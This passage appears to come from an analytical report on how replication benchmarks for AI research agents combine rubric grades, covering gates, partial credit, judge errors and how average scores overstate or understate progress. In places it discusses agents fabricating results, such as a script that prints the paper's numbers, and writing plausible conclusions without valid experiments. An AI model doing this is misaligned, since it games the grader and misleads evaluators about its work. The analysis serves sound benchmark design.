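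One of their examples shows how strict a blocker can be. The task is to write a helper function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in the project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the helper and wrote the others directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but the code would break if someone later changed where the helper sends its messages. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so working code scored zero. That's defensible when deciding whether to accept code into a project that other people will maintain, but it would be a strange reason to give a replication attempt zero.

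*Mind2Web 2* (2025) places gates inside a tree. It tests systems that search the web and write an answer with sources, using 130 tasks with an average of 50 nodes each. Rubric writers mark some nodes as critical, and a parent's score follows from its children in this way:

- If any critical child scores below 1, the parent scores 0.
- If all the critical children score 1, the parent's score is the plain average of the non-critical children.
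- If all the children are critical and all score 1, the parent scores 1.

In one task, the system has to find five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget is critical, so an answer that exceeds it scores zero. The five pieces are non-critical, and each one adds to the score. Within each piece, however, every requirement is critical, so a wardrobe that fails even one earns nothing.

Writers can also mark a node as sequential, so that if one child fails, the children after it aren't graded. If the task is to find a paper and then its first author's email address, there's no point in checking the address for the wrong paper.

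Critical children don't add anything to the average. *Mind2Web 2* treats them as basic conditions an answer must satisfy, and gives credit only for what the answer achieves beyond them. This would be awkward in a replication rubric because, if the code leaf under each contribution were critical, an agent that wrote all the code correctly but ran none of it would score zero, the same as an agent that wrote nothing.

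In *CAP* (2026), a test of agents that operate web browsers, a language model decides which nodes to label critical while it writes the grading script. This takes little effort, but a wrong label can distort the score far more than a wrong weight, because it can cancel all the other credit under the same parent.

### Requiring all the parts together

Evaluators can also count an attempt as successful only if every stage succeeds. In *EXP-Bench*, Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare this with scoring the stages separately, using 461 tasks from 51 AI papers. Each agent receives a research question, an outline of the method and a repository with the relevant scripts removed. The agent has to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion.

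Joint scores were far lower than separate ones. With OpenAI's o3-mini in the OpenHands agent software, the results were:

| What the score requires | Score |
|---|---|
| Design | 18.4% |
| Implementation | 20.3% |
| Code that runs | 15.0% |
| Conclusion | 21.0% |
| Implementation correct and code runs | 2.9% |
| Design, implementation and conclusion all correct | 1.4% |
| All of these, and the code runs | 0.5% |

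Part of the drop occurs because the design and implementation scores are the average shares of criteria that the agents met, while the joint scores count only tasks that were correct throughout. For example, an agent could meet half the design criteria on every task and never produce a complete design.

But the separate scores also include credit that doesn't mean much. Kon and colleagues found that mock code often runs without errors, and that agents can write plausible conclusions with no valid experiment behind them. Requiring an agent to pass every stage removes both kinds of false success. Kon and colleagues also say that joint scores vary less, although a score that is nearly always zero has little room to vary. They still argue for keeping the separate scores, since a joint score of 1.4% doesn't show where the agent is failing.

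The same gap appears in *Mind2Web 2*, where the best system in 2025 averaged 54% with partial credit but completed only 28% of tasks perfectly. On a smaller set of tasks, people averaged 79% but completed only 54% perfectly, so nearly half of their tasks were missing something.

For a replication, applying the joint requirement to each contribution makes more sense than applying it to the whole paper. A contribution would count if the code is right, the experiment runs and the result matches, and the score would be the weighted share of contributions that count. In the example tree, an agent that fully replicates the main result but ignores the ablation would earn 75%. If the requirement applied to the whole paper, the agent would earn nothing, even if it had failed only one leaf.

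### Scoring by the weakest part

A high average can hide a low score on one part of the rubric, so some evaluators also set a minimum for each part. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, counts a task as passed only if the overall score is at least 85% and no component scores below 3 out of 5.

In practice, the minimum made little difference at a pass mark of 85%, probably because a pass mark that high already fails most attempts with a serious weakness in a heavily weighted component. A score of 85% means an average of 4.25 out of 5. If one component scores 2 and all the others score 5, the average reaches 4.25 only if the weak component has no more than a quarter of the weight. A minimum would matter more at a lower pass mark, or for a component that is essential but has little weight.

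The strictest version uses the score of the weakest branch as the score for the whole attempt. This suits a paper whose conclusion needs every contribution to hold, but it ignores importance, so a poorly replicated minor ablation can lower the score of an excellent replication of the main result. The score also depends on how the rubric's writers divided the paper, because adding a branch can lower the minimum but never raise it.

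A geometric mean is less severe than taking the minimum. *ARA* scores a paper on how completely it describes the work and how well the steps connect, then takes the square root of the product of the two scores. If the scores are 75% and 25%, the geometric mean is 43%, compared with 50% for a plain average and 25% for the minimum. The result is zero if either score is zero.

### Three attempts under each rule

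The example tree shows how much the choice of rule matters. The table compares three attempts:

- *Partial*: the attempt described earlier, which has correct code for both contributions and runs the main experiment, but gets the wrong result and never runs the ablation.
- *Copied*: a script prints both results from the paper. The two Result Match leaves pass and all the others fail.
- *Misgraded*: a perfect replication, except that the judge wrongly fails the code leaf for the main result.

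| Rule | Partial | Copied | Misgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 62.5% | 31% | 62.5% |
| Share of leaves passed | 50% | 33% | 83% |
| Code leaves only | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Weakest contribution | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Geometric mean of the contributions | 43% | 35% | 71% |
| Zero unless both results match | 0% | 31% | 62.5% |
| Running requires code, matching requires running | 62.5% | 0% | 25% |
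| Same, but a failed prerequisite leaves 20% | 62.5% | 6% | 35.5% |
| Only complete contributions count | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Every leaf required | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The partial attempt can score anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how its grades are combined. It scores 100% if only code counts, because it contains all the required code, and 0% if only findings count, because it replicated neither of the paper's findings. The weighted average falls between these scores.

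A gate on results scores the copied attempt above the honest partial one. The partial attempt gets zero, while the copied one keeps 31% because it does "match" both results. The weakest-contribution rule can't separate the two attempts. The rules that tie credit for a result to the code and the run behind it do catch the copying. They leave the partial attempt at 62.5%, since none of its credit is for a result without the earlier steps.

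This suggests that a replication rubric should use gates to check that results are valid, and weights to measure how many of them the agent obtained. A gate that required the agent to obtain the results would have set nearly every agent's score to zero in early 2025. A rule that a result earns credit only if the submitted code produced it would not have lowered the score of an agent that didn't fabricate results, as long as the judge graded the code correctly.

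### What gates cost

In the misgraded attempt, the judge wrongly fails the code leaf of a perfect replication. The score drops by 37.5 points under the weighted average and by 75 points when later leaves depend on that leaf. If every leaf is required, the attempt scores zero. This is a realistic risk in PaperBench, because code leaves come first in the chain of dependencies and the judge graded them least accurately.

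The risk of wrongly failing a submission grows quickly with the number of gates. Suppose a judge correctly passes 95% of the leaves that a submission meets, and its mistakes are independent. A perfect submission then gets through ten gates 60% of the time, and through 28 gates, the average number of Result Match leaves in a PaperBench rubric, only 24% of the time. If the judge is right 99% of the time, a perfect submission gets through 28 gates about 75% of the time, but it passes all 416 leaves of an average rubric less than 2% of the time.

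Some judges are accurate enough to make a moderate number of gates workable. In *Mind2Web 2*, people checked 720 of the judge's decisions and found seven real errors, a rate of about 1%. But that judge mostly compares short statements with web pages, which is far easier than deciding whether several files of research code implement a method.

Lv and colleagues found some direct evidence that strict gates can do more harm than good when the judge is unreliable. They trained two small language models three times each, changing only the rule for combining the grades. The scores are averages over three benchmarks for medical, legal and general writing.

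| Rule used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted average | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Soft discounts | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Strict gates removed nearly all the false credit, but also much of the deserved credit. On cases that people had labeled in advance, they kept 23% of the credit for criteria whose prerequisites were met, while soft discounts kept 65%. These results measure how well the models learned from the scores, not how accurately the scores ranked finished work, so they may not carry over to a benchmark. Still, they are a reason not to assume that adding gates will improve a rubric.

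With a soft discount, the copied attempt in the table still keeps 6%, but an evaluator may reasonably think that fabricated results should earn nothing. The best rule may be a strict gate for cheating and a soft discount for ordinary dependencies, where a failed prerequisite could be the judge's mistake.

Confining a gate to one branch also limits how much credit a single failure removes. In *Interlock*, failing an essential criterion sets only its own group of criteria to zero. *Interlock* separates the decision to accept or reject the attempt from the partial credit.

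The other protection is to test the gates before using them. For each *FrontierCode* task, the author first tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution, which exposes gates that are too weak. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference one. If this valid solution fails, the rubric is too rigid. The author must also write four solutions that should score at different levels between 0 and 100%, and a researcher at Cognition reviews the result. When two correct programs differ only in details such as function names, a language model adapts the tests to fit the agent's code.

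Maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, about as long as a PaperBench rubric takes, though each task is a much smaller piece of work. Testing every leaf of a 400-leaf rubric this way would be impractical, but it would be practical to test the five or ten leaves that act as gates. A person could also review every attempt that fails only one of those gates.

### Harder tasks instead of partial credit

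All of these rules combine grades from one large task. Another way to measure partial ability is to set tasks of different sizes and grade each one pass or fail.

In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) present a benchmark called AutoExperiment. They started with four machine learning papers that other researchers had already replicated and whose published code worked. They removed between one and five important functions, averaging about 26 lines each, from that code. The agent receives the rest of the code, the commands that run the experiments, and the paper with all its numerical results deleted. It must write the missing functions, run the experiments and report the results. An attempt passes if every result is within 5% of what the original code produces.

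The number of missing functions takes the place of partial credit. With one function missing, the agents passed between 27% and 37% of the tasks, depending on the model. With two missing, the best pass rate was 9.6%, and with five missing, most models passed almost nothing. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would presumably handle more missing functions before their pass rates fell.

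Much of the drop in the pass rate from one missing function to two, which Kim and colleagues regard as steep, follows from requiring both functions to be right. The best model passed 36.5% of the tasks with one function missing. If its chances on two functions were independent, it would pass 36.5% of 36.5%, or about 13%, with both missing, and it actually passed 9.6%. The tasks also get harder because removing more functions affects more experiments. The average number of tests an attempt has to pass rises from about six with one function missing to nearly twelve with five.

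This design avoids most of the problems with combining grades. Nobody has to choose weights, a program can check the results, and a pass always means the whole experiment worked. An agent can still show progress by passing with three functions missing when it used to fail with two.

However, the small tasks may measure a different skill from the large ones. With one function missing, an agent running GPT-4o often did fairly well without the paper, presumably because it could tell from the surrounding code what the function had to do. The paper mattered more as more code was removed. Success on the easiest tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can turn a written description into an experiment, and even removing five functions leaves most of the original repository in place.

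The method also requires original code that runs and reproduces the paper's results. That would rule out many papers in PaperBench, because their published repositories are often incomplete.

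## Reading the score: where it overstates progress

An attempt can earn most of its PaperBench credit for code that never ran or for experiments that gave the wrong answer. A score of 41% therefore doesn't mean that the attempt reproduced about 41% of the paper's results or completed two fifths of the work. How much the score overstates progress depends on how often partial success leads to a correct result, and several benchmarks now have data on this.

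### PaperBench scores by requirement type

Starace and colleagues broke down their 2025 scores by type of leaf. The human row combines the best attempt on each of three papers, and the other rows cover all 20.

| | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, free to stop early | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, free to stop early | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
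| o1, made to work for 12 hours | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| o1, made to work for 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| Best human attempts | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total score of 21 points is 30 times its score for matching results. Code leaves carry a little over half of the weight, so they supplied at least 20 of those points. The best human attempts did much better but still scored under 10% on results, and between 29 and 37 of their 41.4 points came from code.

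Changes in the total can mislead too. When Starace and colleagues stopped o1 from finishing early, its total rose from 13.2% to 24.4%. The total almost doubled because o1 wrote about twice as much correct code, but its execution score didn't improve and it still matched no results. Tripling its time to 36 hours then added only 1.6 points to the total, even though o1 matched its first results with the extra time.

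*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that an agent that wrote plausible code and one that reproduced the paper's number can leave the same files in the repository. Only a record of the run can show which one happened. Of the systems the survey covers, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds and execution records someone else would need to check a number.

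Nobody seems to have published a similar breakdown of PaperBench scores for the models of late 2026. *ReproAgent* (2026), which describes a system for turning papers into code, uses the Code-Dev version of the benchmark, so its scores don't cover execution or results. In *AgentTime* (2026), Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave current agents three PaperBench papers to test whether agents work for as long as they're asked to. The requested times ranged from five minutes to 3.3 hours, so even the total scores would be hard to compare with those from OpenAI's 12-hour runs.

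### Current agents on PAPERBENCHX

The closest substitute is *PAPERBENCHX*, which scored ten current agents by stage in October 2026. Of its 93 tasks, only those in robotics are close to machine learning. In each task, the agent tries to reproduce one claim from a paper, and the median rubric has 38 requirements.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59.08%, but it exceeded 90% on only 13 tasks (13.98%). In early 2025, agents wrote code that they rarely got to run, whereas GPT-6 Astra scored almost as high on execution (69%) as on modeling (73%). Most of the points it lost were in validation, the stage that checks whether the numbers support the paper's claim, where it scored 53%.

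The gap between writing code and running it seems to have mostly closed, but the gap between running an experiment and getting the right result remains. The comparison with PaperBench is rough because agents in *PAPERBENCHX* get a machine with the scientific software already installed and a specification of the required outputs, both of which should make the experiment easier to run.

GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% but achieved a full reproduction on only 14% of tasks, so reading its average score as its chance of fully reproducing a paper overstates that chance by a factor of about four. Part of the gap comes from the threshold, since *PAPERBENCHX* defines a full reproduction as a score above 90% on the same rubric. An agent that averages 59% can exceed 90% on at most about 66% of tasks, even if it scores zero on all the others. GPT-6 Astra fell far below that ceiling because it made substantial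 progress on many tasks instead of finishing some and failing the rest.

Attempts that went well in the early stages also usually fell short of full reproduction. Of the 930 attempts by all ten agents, 304 scored at least 80% on both modeling and execution. Only 53 of these (17.4%) were full reproductions. The 304 attempts averaged 58% on validation, which carries about two thirds of the weight, so their overall scores probably averaged around 70% even though most were not full reproductions.

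Attempts at two tasks earned a good deal of credit for results that an engineer would have no use for. On a task involving an edge coupler, a component that passes light between an optical fiber and a chip, GPT-6 Astra received full credit for execution but 41.9% for validation. On the other task, several agents completed a simulation of a smartphone antenna that the evaluators could rerun, but the simulated antenna didn't perform as the paper reported.

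Even the 90% cutoff can be generous. Of the ten agents' 80 full reproductions, 27 scored below 80% on modeling, execution, or both. Validation has so much weight that an attempt can count as a full reproduction despite a noticeable fault in how it built or ran the experiment. *PRBench* has a stricter rule for its physics tasks, where a run succeeds only if it scores above 0.9 on each of four dimensions. This may be partly why no agent completed any of them.

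The 80 full reproductions also came from only 22 tasks, 11 of which were completed by no more than two agents each. Average scores ranged from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science. GPT-6 Astra's full-reproduction rate of 14% therefore averages tasks it could nearly always do with tasks it could hardly ever do, so the rate is a poor guide to its chances on a particular paper.

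### One chosen result per paper

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe et al.) is closer to PaperBench in subject, since its 100 papers come from NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. It counts a run that scores at least 8 out of 10 as reproducing its chosen result, and one that scores at least 6 as reproducing it at least partially.

The strongest of the four agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged 5.13 and reproduced 27 of the 100 results. The weakest, MiniMax-M2.7, averaged 3.03 and reproduced 10. As percentages, their average scores are about two and three times their success rates, respectively. The success counts come from a language-model auditor, whose verdicts agreed fairly well with those of three people who graded nearly all the runs (an F1 score of 0.82).

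Salunkhe and colleagues conclude that agents differ more in how far they get than in how often they finish. Their clearest evidence comes from the 33 papers for which the agent had the code but had to train the model itself. Muse Spark 1.2 reached at least a partial result on 23 of these papers and MiniMax-M2.7 on 9. Full reproductions ranged from 5 to 9 per agent, too narrow a range to rank agents that attempted each paper once.

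The pattern is less clear across all 100 papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average mark is 1.7 times MiniMax-M2.7's, but DeepSeek reproduced 2.7 times as many results. So the average mark makes both agents look closer to success than they are, but it doesn't necessarily exaggerate the difference between them.

The run records partly explain why so many runs stopped at a partial result. The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 runs, was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 46, the agent ran the wrong experiment. In a further 76, the agent followed the paper faithfully but its results fell outside the tolerance, which may not be the agent's fault. Lack of computing power was rarely the problem, since unsuccessful runs used only 29% of their available GPU time on average.

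### Rubric scores checked against a separate test

*PAPERBENCHX* and *RECLAIM* use the same mark to determine how much partial credit an attempt gets and whether it counts as a success. Two biology benchmarks measure these separately, so they allow a better test of what a high rubric score means.

*scBench-Long* gives an agent raw data on gene activity in individual cells and a scientific question. The agent must answer in a fixed vocabulary, and a program marks the answer right or wrong. Up to four language-model judges also read the record of the agent's work and score it on a rubric of key decisions, such as choosing the right groups of cells to compare. SpatialBench-Long, introduced in *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026), uses the same design for data that also record where in the tissue each measurement was taken.

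In one of their tasks, the agent must identify which patterns of gene activity characterize the parts of a lung tumor most closely related to its distant metastases. It has to find the tumor regions, trace their ancestry from inherited DNA edits, pick out the related area, and compare its gene activity with the rest of the tumor. The agent can do nearly all of this correctly, then look at only one layer of the tumor at the end and choose the wrong pattern. The rubric still gives it considerable credit.

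| | *scBench-Long* | SpatialBench-Long |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the right answer | 11.7% | 5.9% |
| Average rubric score, right answer | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| Average rubric score, wrong answer | 58.7% | 45.8% |
| Chance that a right run outscores a wrong one | 77% | 79% |
| Right answers among the top-scoring tenth of runs | 44% | 34% |

Rubric scores do help predict success. In *scBench-Long*, a run in the top tenth by score was almost four times as likely to be right as an average run. But more than half of the runs in the top tenth reached the wrong conclusion, and a typical wrong run scored nearly 59%. Wrong answers are so common that they outnumber right ones even at scores typical of successful runs.

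Analyses that the judges rated as good often ended in a wrong answer. Inconsistent grading doesn't explain this, because the judges agreed on how good the analyses were. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.90 in *scBench-Long* and 0.93 in *SpatialBench-Long*.

There are two reasons to expect a smaller gap in replication. The answer checkers in these benchmarks can reject a valid conclusion that their designers didn't anticipate, so some answers marked wrong may be right. The agents in these benchmarks also don't know what conclusion they should reach, whereas an agent replicating a paper can compare its result with the published one and look for a mistake if the two differ.

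A similar gap appears in ordinary programming. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in its 2025 *Research Update* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the project's own tests on 38% of attempts at 18 software tasks. METR's staff reviewed 15 submissions and found that none was ready to merge.

### How small failures add up

Suppose a rubric has n equally weighted requirements and an agent meets each one with probability p, independently of the others. Its expected score is p, but its chance of meeting every requirement is p multiplied by itself n times:

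chance of a full reproduction = pⁿ

| Expected score | 10 requirements | 100 requirements | 416 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 66% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 2% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Under 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Under 0.001% |

On a paper with 100 requirements, an agent that improves from 90% to 95% halves its mistakes but still almost never reproduces the whole paper. Nearly all the increase in its chance of a full reproduction comes in the last few percentage points. To have a 50% chance, it needs an expected score of 99.3% with 100 requirements, or 99.8% with the 416 in an average PaperBench rubric.

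These figures assume that failures are independent, but in practice they tend to occur together, because a single bug can fail ten leaves and some papers are easier than others. If the 100 requirements form ten groups of ten, and each group passes or fails as a unit, an agent with an expected score of 95% completes 60% of its attempts instead of 0.6%. If all 100 pass or fail together, it completes 95%. The chance of a perfect attempt can't exceed the expected score, but it can be almost anything below it.

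In the *PAPERBENCHX* data, GPT-6 Astra scored above 90% on about one task in seven. If it had met each of 38 equally weighted requirements with an independent probability of 59%, it would have done so on fewer than one task in 100,000. Compounding explains why full reproductions are much rarer than the average score suggests, but evaluators can't estimate how rare with a formula that assumes independence.

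Many requirements also matter less than the formula implies, because a missing minor ablation doesn't invalidate the main result. The chance of reproducing a single finding depends on how many steps lead to it. If there are 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all 20 right about 36% of the time.

An early mistake in such a chain can lower the score only slightly and still ruin the outcome. Suppose an agent does everything in an average PaperBench rubric correctly except for one data preparation step, and that error makes every result wrong. The attempt fails one code leaf and all 28 result leaves, so it passes 93% of the leaves without reproducing any of the paper's findings. Its score would depend on the weights but could easily be high.

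Diks and colleagues similarly attribute the failures in SpatialBench-Long to errors in individual steps that accumulate over a long analysis, rather than to a lack of general knowledge about biology.

Agents can interrupt this process by checking their work. In the successful *RECLAIM* runs that required rebuilding a method, the agent compared the rebuilt part with a number in the original paper before using much computing time on it. An agent that does this at every stage may make many errors at first and still finish with a correct result. The formula's probabilities should therefore describe the work after debugging, and an agent can greatly improve its chance of a full reproduction by getting better at finding its own mistakes.

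### What the score was designed to do

Defenders of partial credit can reply that Starace and colleagues designed the score to rise gradually as agents improve, not to estimate the chance of success. For most of an agent's development, even a score that did this perfectly would be much higher than the rate of full replication, so the gap between the two isn't evidence of a fault.

*Messier* (2026), a collection of results from many agent benchmarks, points out that a stricter measure would also give near misses and total failures the same zero. This is a particular problem in training. Falck and colleagues use their rubric scores as the reward in GRPO, a method that has a model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt scores zero, the model has nothing to learn from. A rubric that scores one failed attempt at 30%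 and another at 50% gives the model a way to improve, even if neither attempt is useful as a replication.

This reply is right about the purpose of the score, and the data can partly show whether agents with higher average scores complete more tasks. Across the ten agents in *PAPERBENCHX*, the correlation between average score and full rate is about 0.90, but the relationship is uneven. GPT-6 Astra completed 13 tasks and four other agents completed seven each, although its average score was only six or seven points above the highest of those four. The correlation is also partly automatic, since both figures come from the same rubric scores.

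SpatialBench-Long checks answers separately from its rubric, and those checks show less progress. Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the most right answers, with 8 in 72 runs, but averaged only 46.5% on the rubric. GPT-5.4, run in the same agent software, averaged about 63% and got 4 right. These counts are too small to show that Gemini is better, but they don't support GPT-5.4's 16-point lead on the rubric. Diks and colleagues think the scores partly reflect each model's working style.

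The clearest counterexample comes from PaperBench itself, where o1's total score nearly doubled although it ran no more of the experiments and matched no more of the results. The gain reflected real progress in writing research code, but none in the later stages, which held more than half of the points o1 was still missing.

The reply is weakest when someone uses the score to decide whether a model can do research engineering on its own, a use that Starace and colleagues propose. They cautioned in 2025 that agents were still far from competent at the full range of tasks. But a company that set a safety threshold at, say, 50% would treat very different abilities as equal. One agent could reach it by writing nearly all the code and running none of it, and another by fully replicating half of each paper.

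## Reading the score: where it understates progress

An attempt that scores 50% may need only a one-line fix, because a single fault can stop every experiment in the rerun. Judges also reject valid code, and correct experiments sometimes miss the published number by chance. An evaluator needs to know what a sound attempt would score to measure how much credit it loses in these ways.

### What a sound replication would score

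PaperBench defines 100% as a perfect replication, but Starace and colleagues don't expect even the papers' original code to reach it. The repositories are often incomplete or buggy, and they lack the reproduce.sh script. Without that script, a repository can earn credit only for code, so it would score at most 50–60% on an average paper, however good its code was. Someone could write the script fairly quickly, but adding missing experiments would take longer.

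Nobody seems to have published a PaperBench score for an original codebase, with or without an added script, or for a replication that experts had separately confirmed as sound. The closest are the human-graded submissions that Starace and colleagues used to test their judge. They made some of these by modifying the original code, but all are partial replications. The highest score that a sound attempt can realistically get is therefore unknown, and could be 98% or 80%.

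Authors' code has been scored, but on a different scale. In *Paper2Code*, Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025) used o3-mini to rate the official repositories of 90 machine learning papers out of 5, and the averages for the three conferences were between 4.80 and 4.84. These ratings don't show that the same code would do well on PaperBench. Seo and colleagues had picked repositories that another model, GPT-4o, rated highly, and o3-mini's ratings depended on its own selection of which components mattered. Code from their own system, PaperCoder, averaged over 4.7 on this scale but only 45% on PaperBench Code-Dev, although the two tests used different papers.

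Software patches give better evidence that rubric scores can understate progress. Gerek and colleagues used their rubrics to grade the 500 reference patches in their dataset, each of which had resolved its issue. The patches averaged 81%, with a median of 88%. Only 12% met every requirement, and 9% scored below 50%. More than half would fail the 90% threshold from *PAPERBENCHX*.

Gerek and colleagues can't tell how much of the loss comes from unnecessary requirements, real shortcomings in the patches, or mistakes by the judge. A language model wrote their rubrics, and no author checked them, so PaperBench's rubrics may be fairer. But they are about 40 times as long, which makes a perfect score less likely.

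*PAPERBENCHX* already has most of what is needed to measure the highest achievable score. Before admitting a task, it reruns a private reference solution through the same procedure as the agents' submissions, which shows that the task is feasible with the software and time provided. It also scores a successful attempt to check the rubric. It doesn't publish these scores, so readers can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra's average of 59% should be judged against 100% or a lower maximum.

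### One fault, many failed leaves

Suppose an agent writes correct code that would reproduce both the main result and the ablation in the example rubric, but one faulty line in reproduce.sh stops the run. The score depends on where that line is.

| Where the script stops | Score | Score after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Before any experiment starts | 44% | 100% |
| After running the main experiment, before saving its results | 62.5% | 100% |
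| After saving the main result, before the ablation | 81% | 100% |

The same one-line repair can raise a score by 19 to 56 points, depending on the rubric. On an average PaperBench paper, an otherwise perfect attempt that failed to start would lose 40 to 50 points. One early crash can fail all 1,815 Execution leaves and all 22 Result Match leaves in the rubric on physics-informed networks, but only 49 leaves in the rubric on forgetting.

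Even a shell setting can change how many points are lost to a crash. By default, a shell script continues to the next command after one fails, so a crash in one experiment needn't affect the others. If the agent has set the script to stop at the first error, which many programmers consider good practice, the later experiments don't run.

Rerunning the script on a fresh machine makes faults of this kind more likely. *PaperBench Scoring Design*, a document on the Inspect Evals version of the benchmark, lists what a script may accidentally depend on: packages the agent installed on its own machine, files outside the submission folder, and leftover settings. A script can work every time the agent tests it and then fail in the rerun because it never installs a package. In its instructions, OpenAI advises the agent to test the script regularly and mentions that Docker is available for creating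 a clean environment, so the lost points are partly a fair penalty for poor testing.

Submissions lose some points because of the evaluator's setup. The same design document describes leaving files over 10 MB out of the exported submission, while OpenAI's instructions allow up to 1 GB in total. A script that needs a 50 MB data file could run under OpenAI's rules but crash under the 10 MB limit. The evaluators in *PAPERBENCHX* avoid a related loss. If their grading tools fail to read a file, they withhold the grade and repair the tool instead of giving the leaf a zero.

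There is some evidence that real attempts contain small faults that stop the code from running. Seo and colleagues tried to run the repositories PaperCoder generated for five papers and fixed whatever prevented this. They changed only 0.81% of the lines on average, for instance to replace an outdated function call or correct a data type. They also adapted the input data where necessary, so the line count leaves out some of the work.

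Code that ran didn't always produce the right results. In a check of five repositories, four reproduced the paper's results at least partially, and the fifth failed because of its loss function. Seo and colleagues also scored PaperCoder on ten PaperBench papers with the full rubric, after a language model had debugged any code that crashed, and it averaged 28%. Crashes can't explain most of the missing credit unless the debugging often failed.

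The 44% score greatly understates how close the submission is to finished, but it overstates what the submission reproduced, since a script that never starts reproduces nothing. An evaluator can assess both by allowing a small repair, such as ten changed lines, and reporting the score before and after. The repair should only get the script running, or the evaluator may end up replicating the paper for the agent.

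### Experiments the agent skipped

An agent can't see the rubric, so it can make sensible choices and still lose points. OpenAI instructs it to reproduce as many of the core contributions as it can and to judge their importance itself. Suppose an agent has time for three of a paper's five experiments and picks the three that most readers would consider central. If the paper's author gave 40% of the rubric's weight to the other two, the agent can't score above 60%.

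The score may be a fair measure of how much of the paper the agent covered, but it is a poor measure of how well the agent did the work it chose. Starace and colleagues don't report a comparison of the same agent with and without access to the rubric, which would show how many points it loses by guessing wrong about what the rubric covers.

Time limits make omissions more common. While developing *SA-Bench*, its researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on five papers with the code-only version of PaperBench and sorted the 312 leaves that scored zero by type of failure. Some had a wrong value, and others had an altered or missing algorithm or steps in the wrong order. In others, the agent had not implemented a dataset, a comparison method or a test environment. But each run was limited to 15 minutes, so these failures don't show that the model couldn't do the work.

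### Valid work that the judge rejects

One failed leaf in the same pilot concerned the paper on functional reward encodings. The judge acknowledged that the submission partially implemented the reward functions and described the evaluation tasks, but gave the leaf zero because the submission had no code to set up the environment.

Even a judge that applies a requirement correctly can reject a valid method if the wording is too narrow. Gerek and colleagues told their rubric writer to include only requirements that any correct solution could meet. Even so, the reference patches scored lowest on requirements about which files and functions to change (75%) and highest on those about avoiding collateral damage (88%). A correct change can often go in more than one place, so some of the file requirements were probably too specific.

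Their comparison of working patches supports this. A working patch outscored a failing patch for the same issue 87% of the time when it resembled the reference solution, but only 76% of the time when it was written differently. Some of the difference may arise because the model memorized the reference solutions, which were public before its training. Either way, a correct but unusual solution is at a disadvantage. The same could happen on PaperBench if a paper's author describes a requirement with their own code in mind.

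*PAPERBENCHX* reduces this risk by having experts decide in advance which alternative methods are acceptable. The grader also accepts equivalent file layouts and units if the agent documents them. That should prevent many unfair failures, but nobody can list every valid method.

The judge may also fail correct code that it never sees. It reads only selected files from a long submission, but is told that it has all of them and should treat anything missing as a failure. In the *SA-Bench* pilot, the judge failed one leaf partly because a required number of steps, 500, was not "observable in the provided files". It is unclear from this wording whether the number appeared elsewhere in the repository. Models that can read more text at once should make this error less often.

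### Limits on the rerun

OpenAI tells the agent that reproduce.sh can run for up to seven days, but Starace and colleagues limited it to 12 hours in their 2025 experiments. The shorter limit did not affect the scripts, which all finished in time and took only five and a half minutes on average.

The 12-hour limit may matter for stronger agents. Suppose a complete set of experiments takes 40 hours on the A10 GPU. An agent that relies on the promised seven days and saves all its tables at the end would get no credit for results, because the rerun would stop before any were saved. If it had run the most important experiments first and saved each result as it finished, it would get part of that credit. Starace and colleagues say future evaluations may need longer reruns, but they don't report whether a complete replication of each paper would fit within 12 hours.

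Code can also fail when it is rerun on a different type of machine. In four of the human attempts on PaperBench, the participants used a more powerful A100 GPU because A10s were unavailable, but the rerun still used an A10. A program that fits in an A100's memory can crash on an A10, which has less. Starace and colleagues mention the A100s only as a possible advantage for the participants, which they expected to be insignificant.

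In tests by Salunkhe and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7 failed eight times to install software on papers with code, data and trained weights available. Five of those failures happened because a package had no ready-made version for the test cluster's processors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran into the same missing versions and, on one paper, got around the problem by building the package from source. Hardware can therefore make a task harder without making it impossible, so an evaluator can't simply excuse every failure that involves it.

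### Faithful runs that miss the target

In *RECLAIM*, 76 of the 400 runs were faithful but landed outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions on the same cluster for comparison, so they can't separate the agents' errors in these runs from the effects of random seeds and hardware. If all 76 had missed only by chance, the true share of successful reproductions would be 37% instead of 18%.

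The real figure is probably well below 37%. In 24 of the 76 runs, the agent only had to evaluate the authors' trained weights, so randomness in training can't explain the miss. Those 24 were 18% of all runs on papers where the agent had the weights. The share was 28% on papers where the agent had to train the model with the authors' code. Random variation in training may explain part of the difference, but training also gives an agent more chances to make mistakes.

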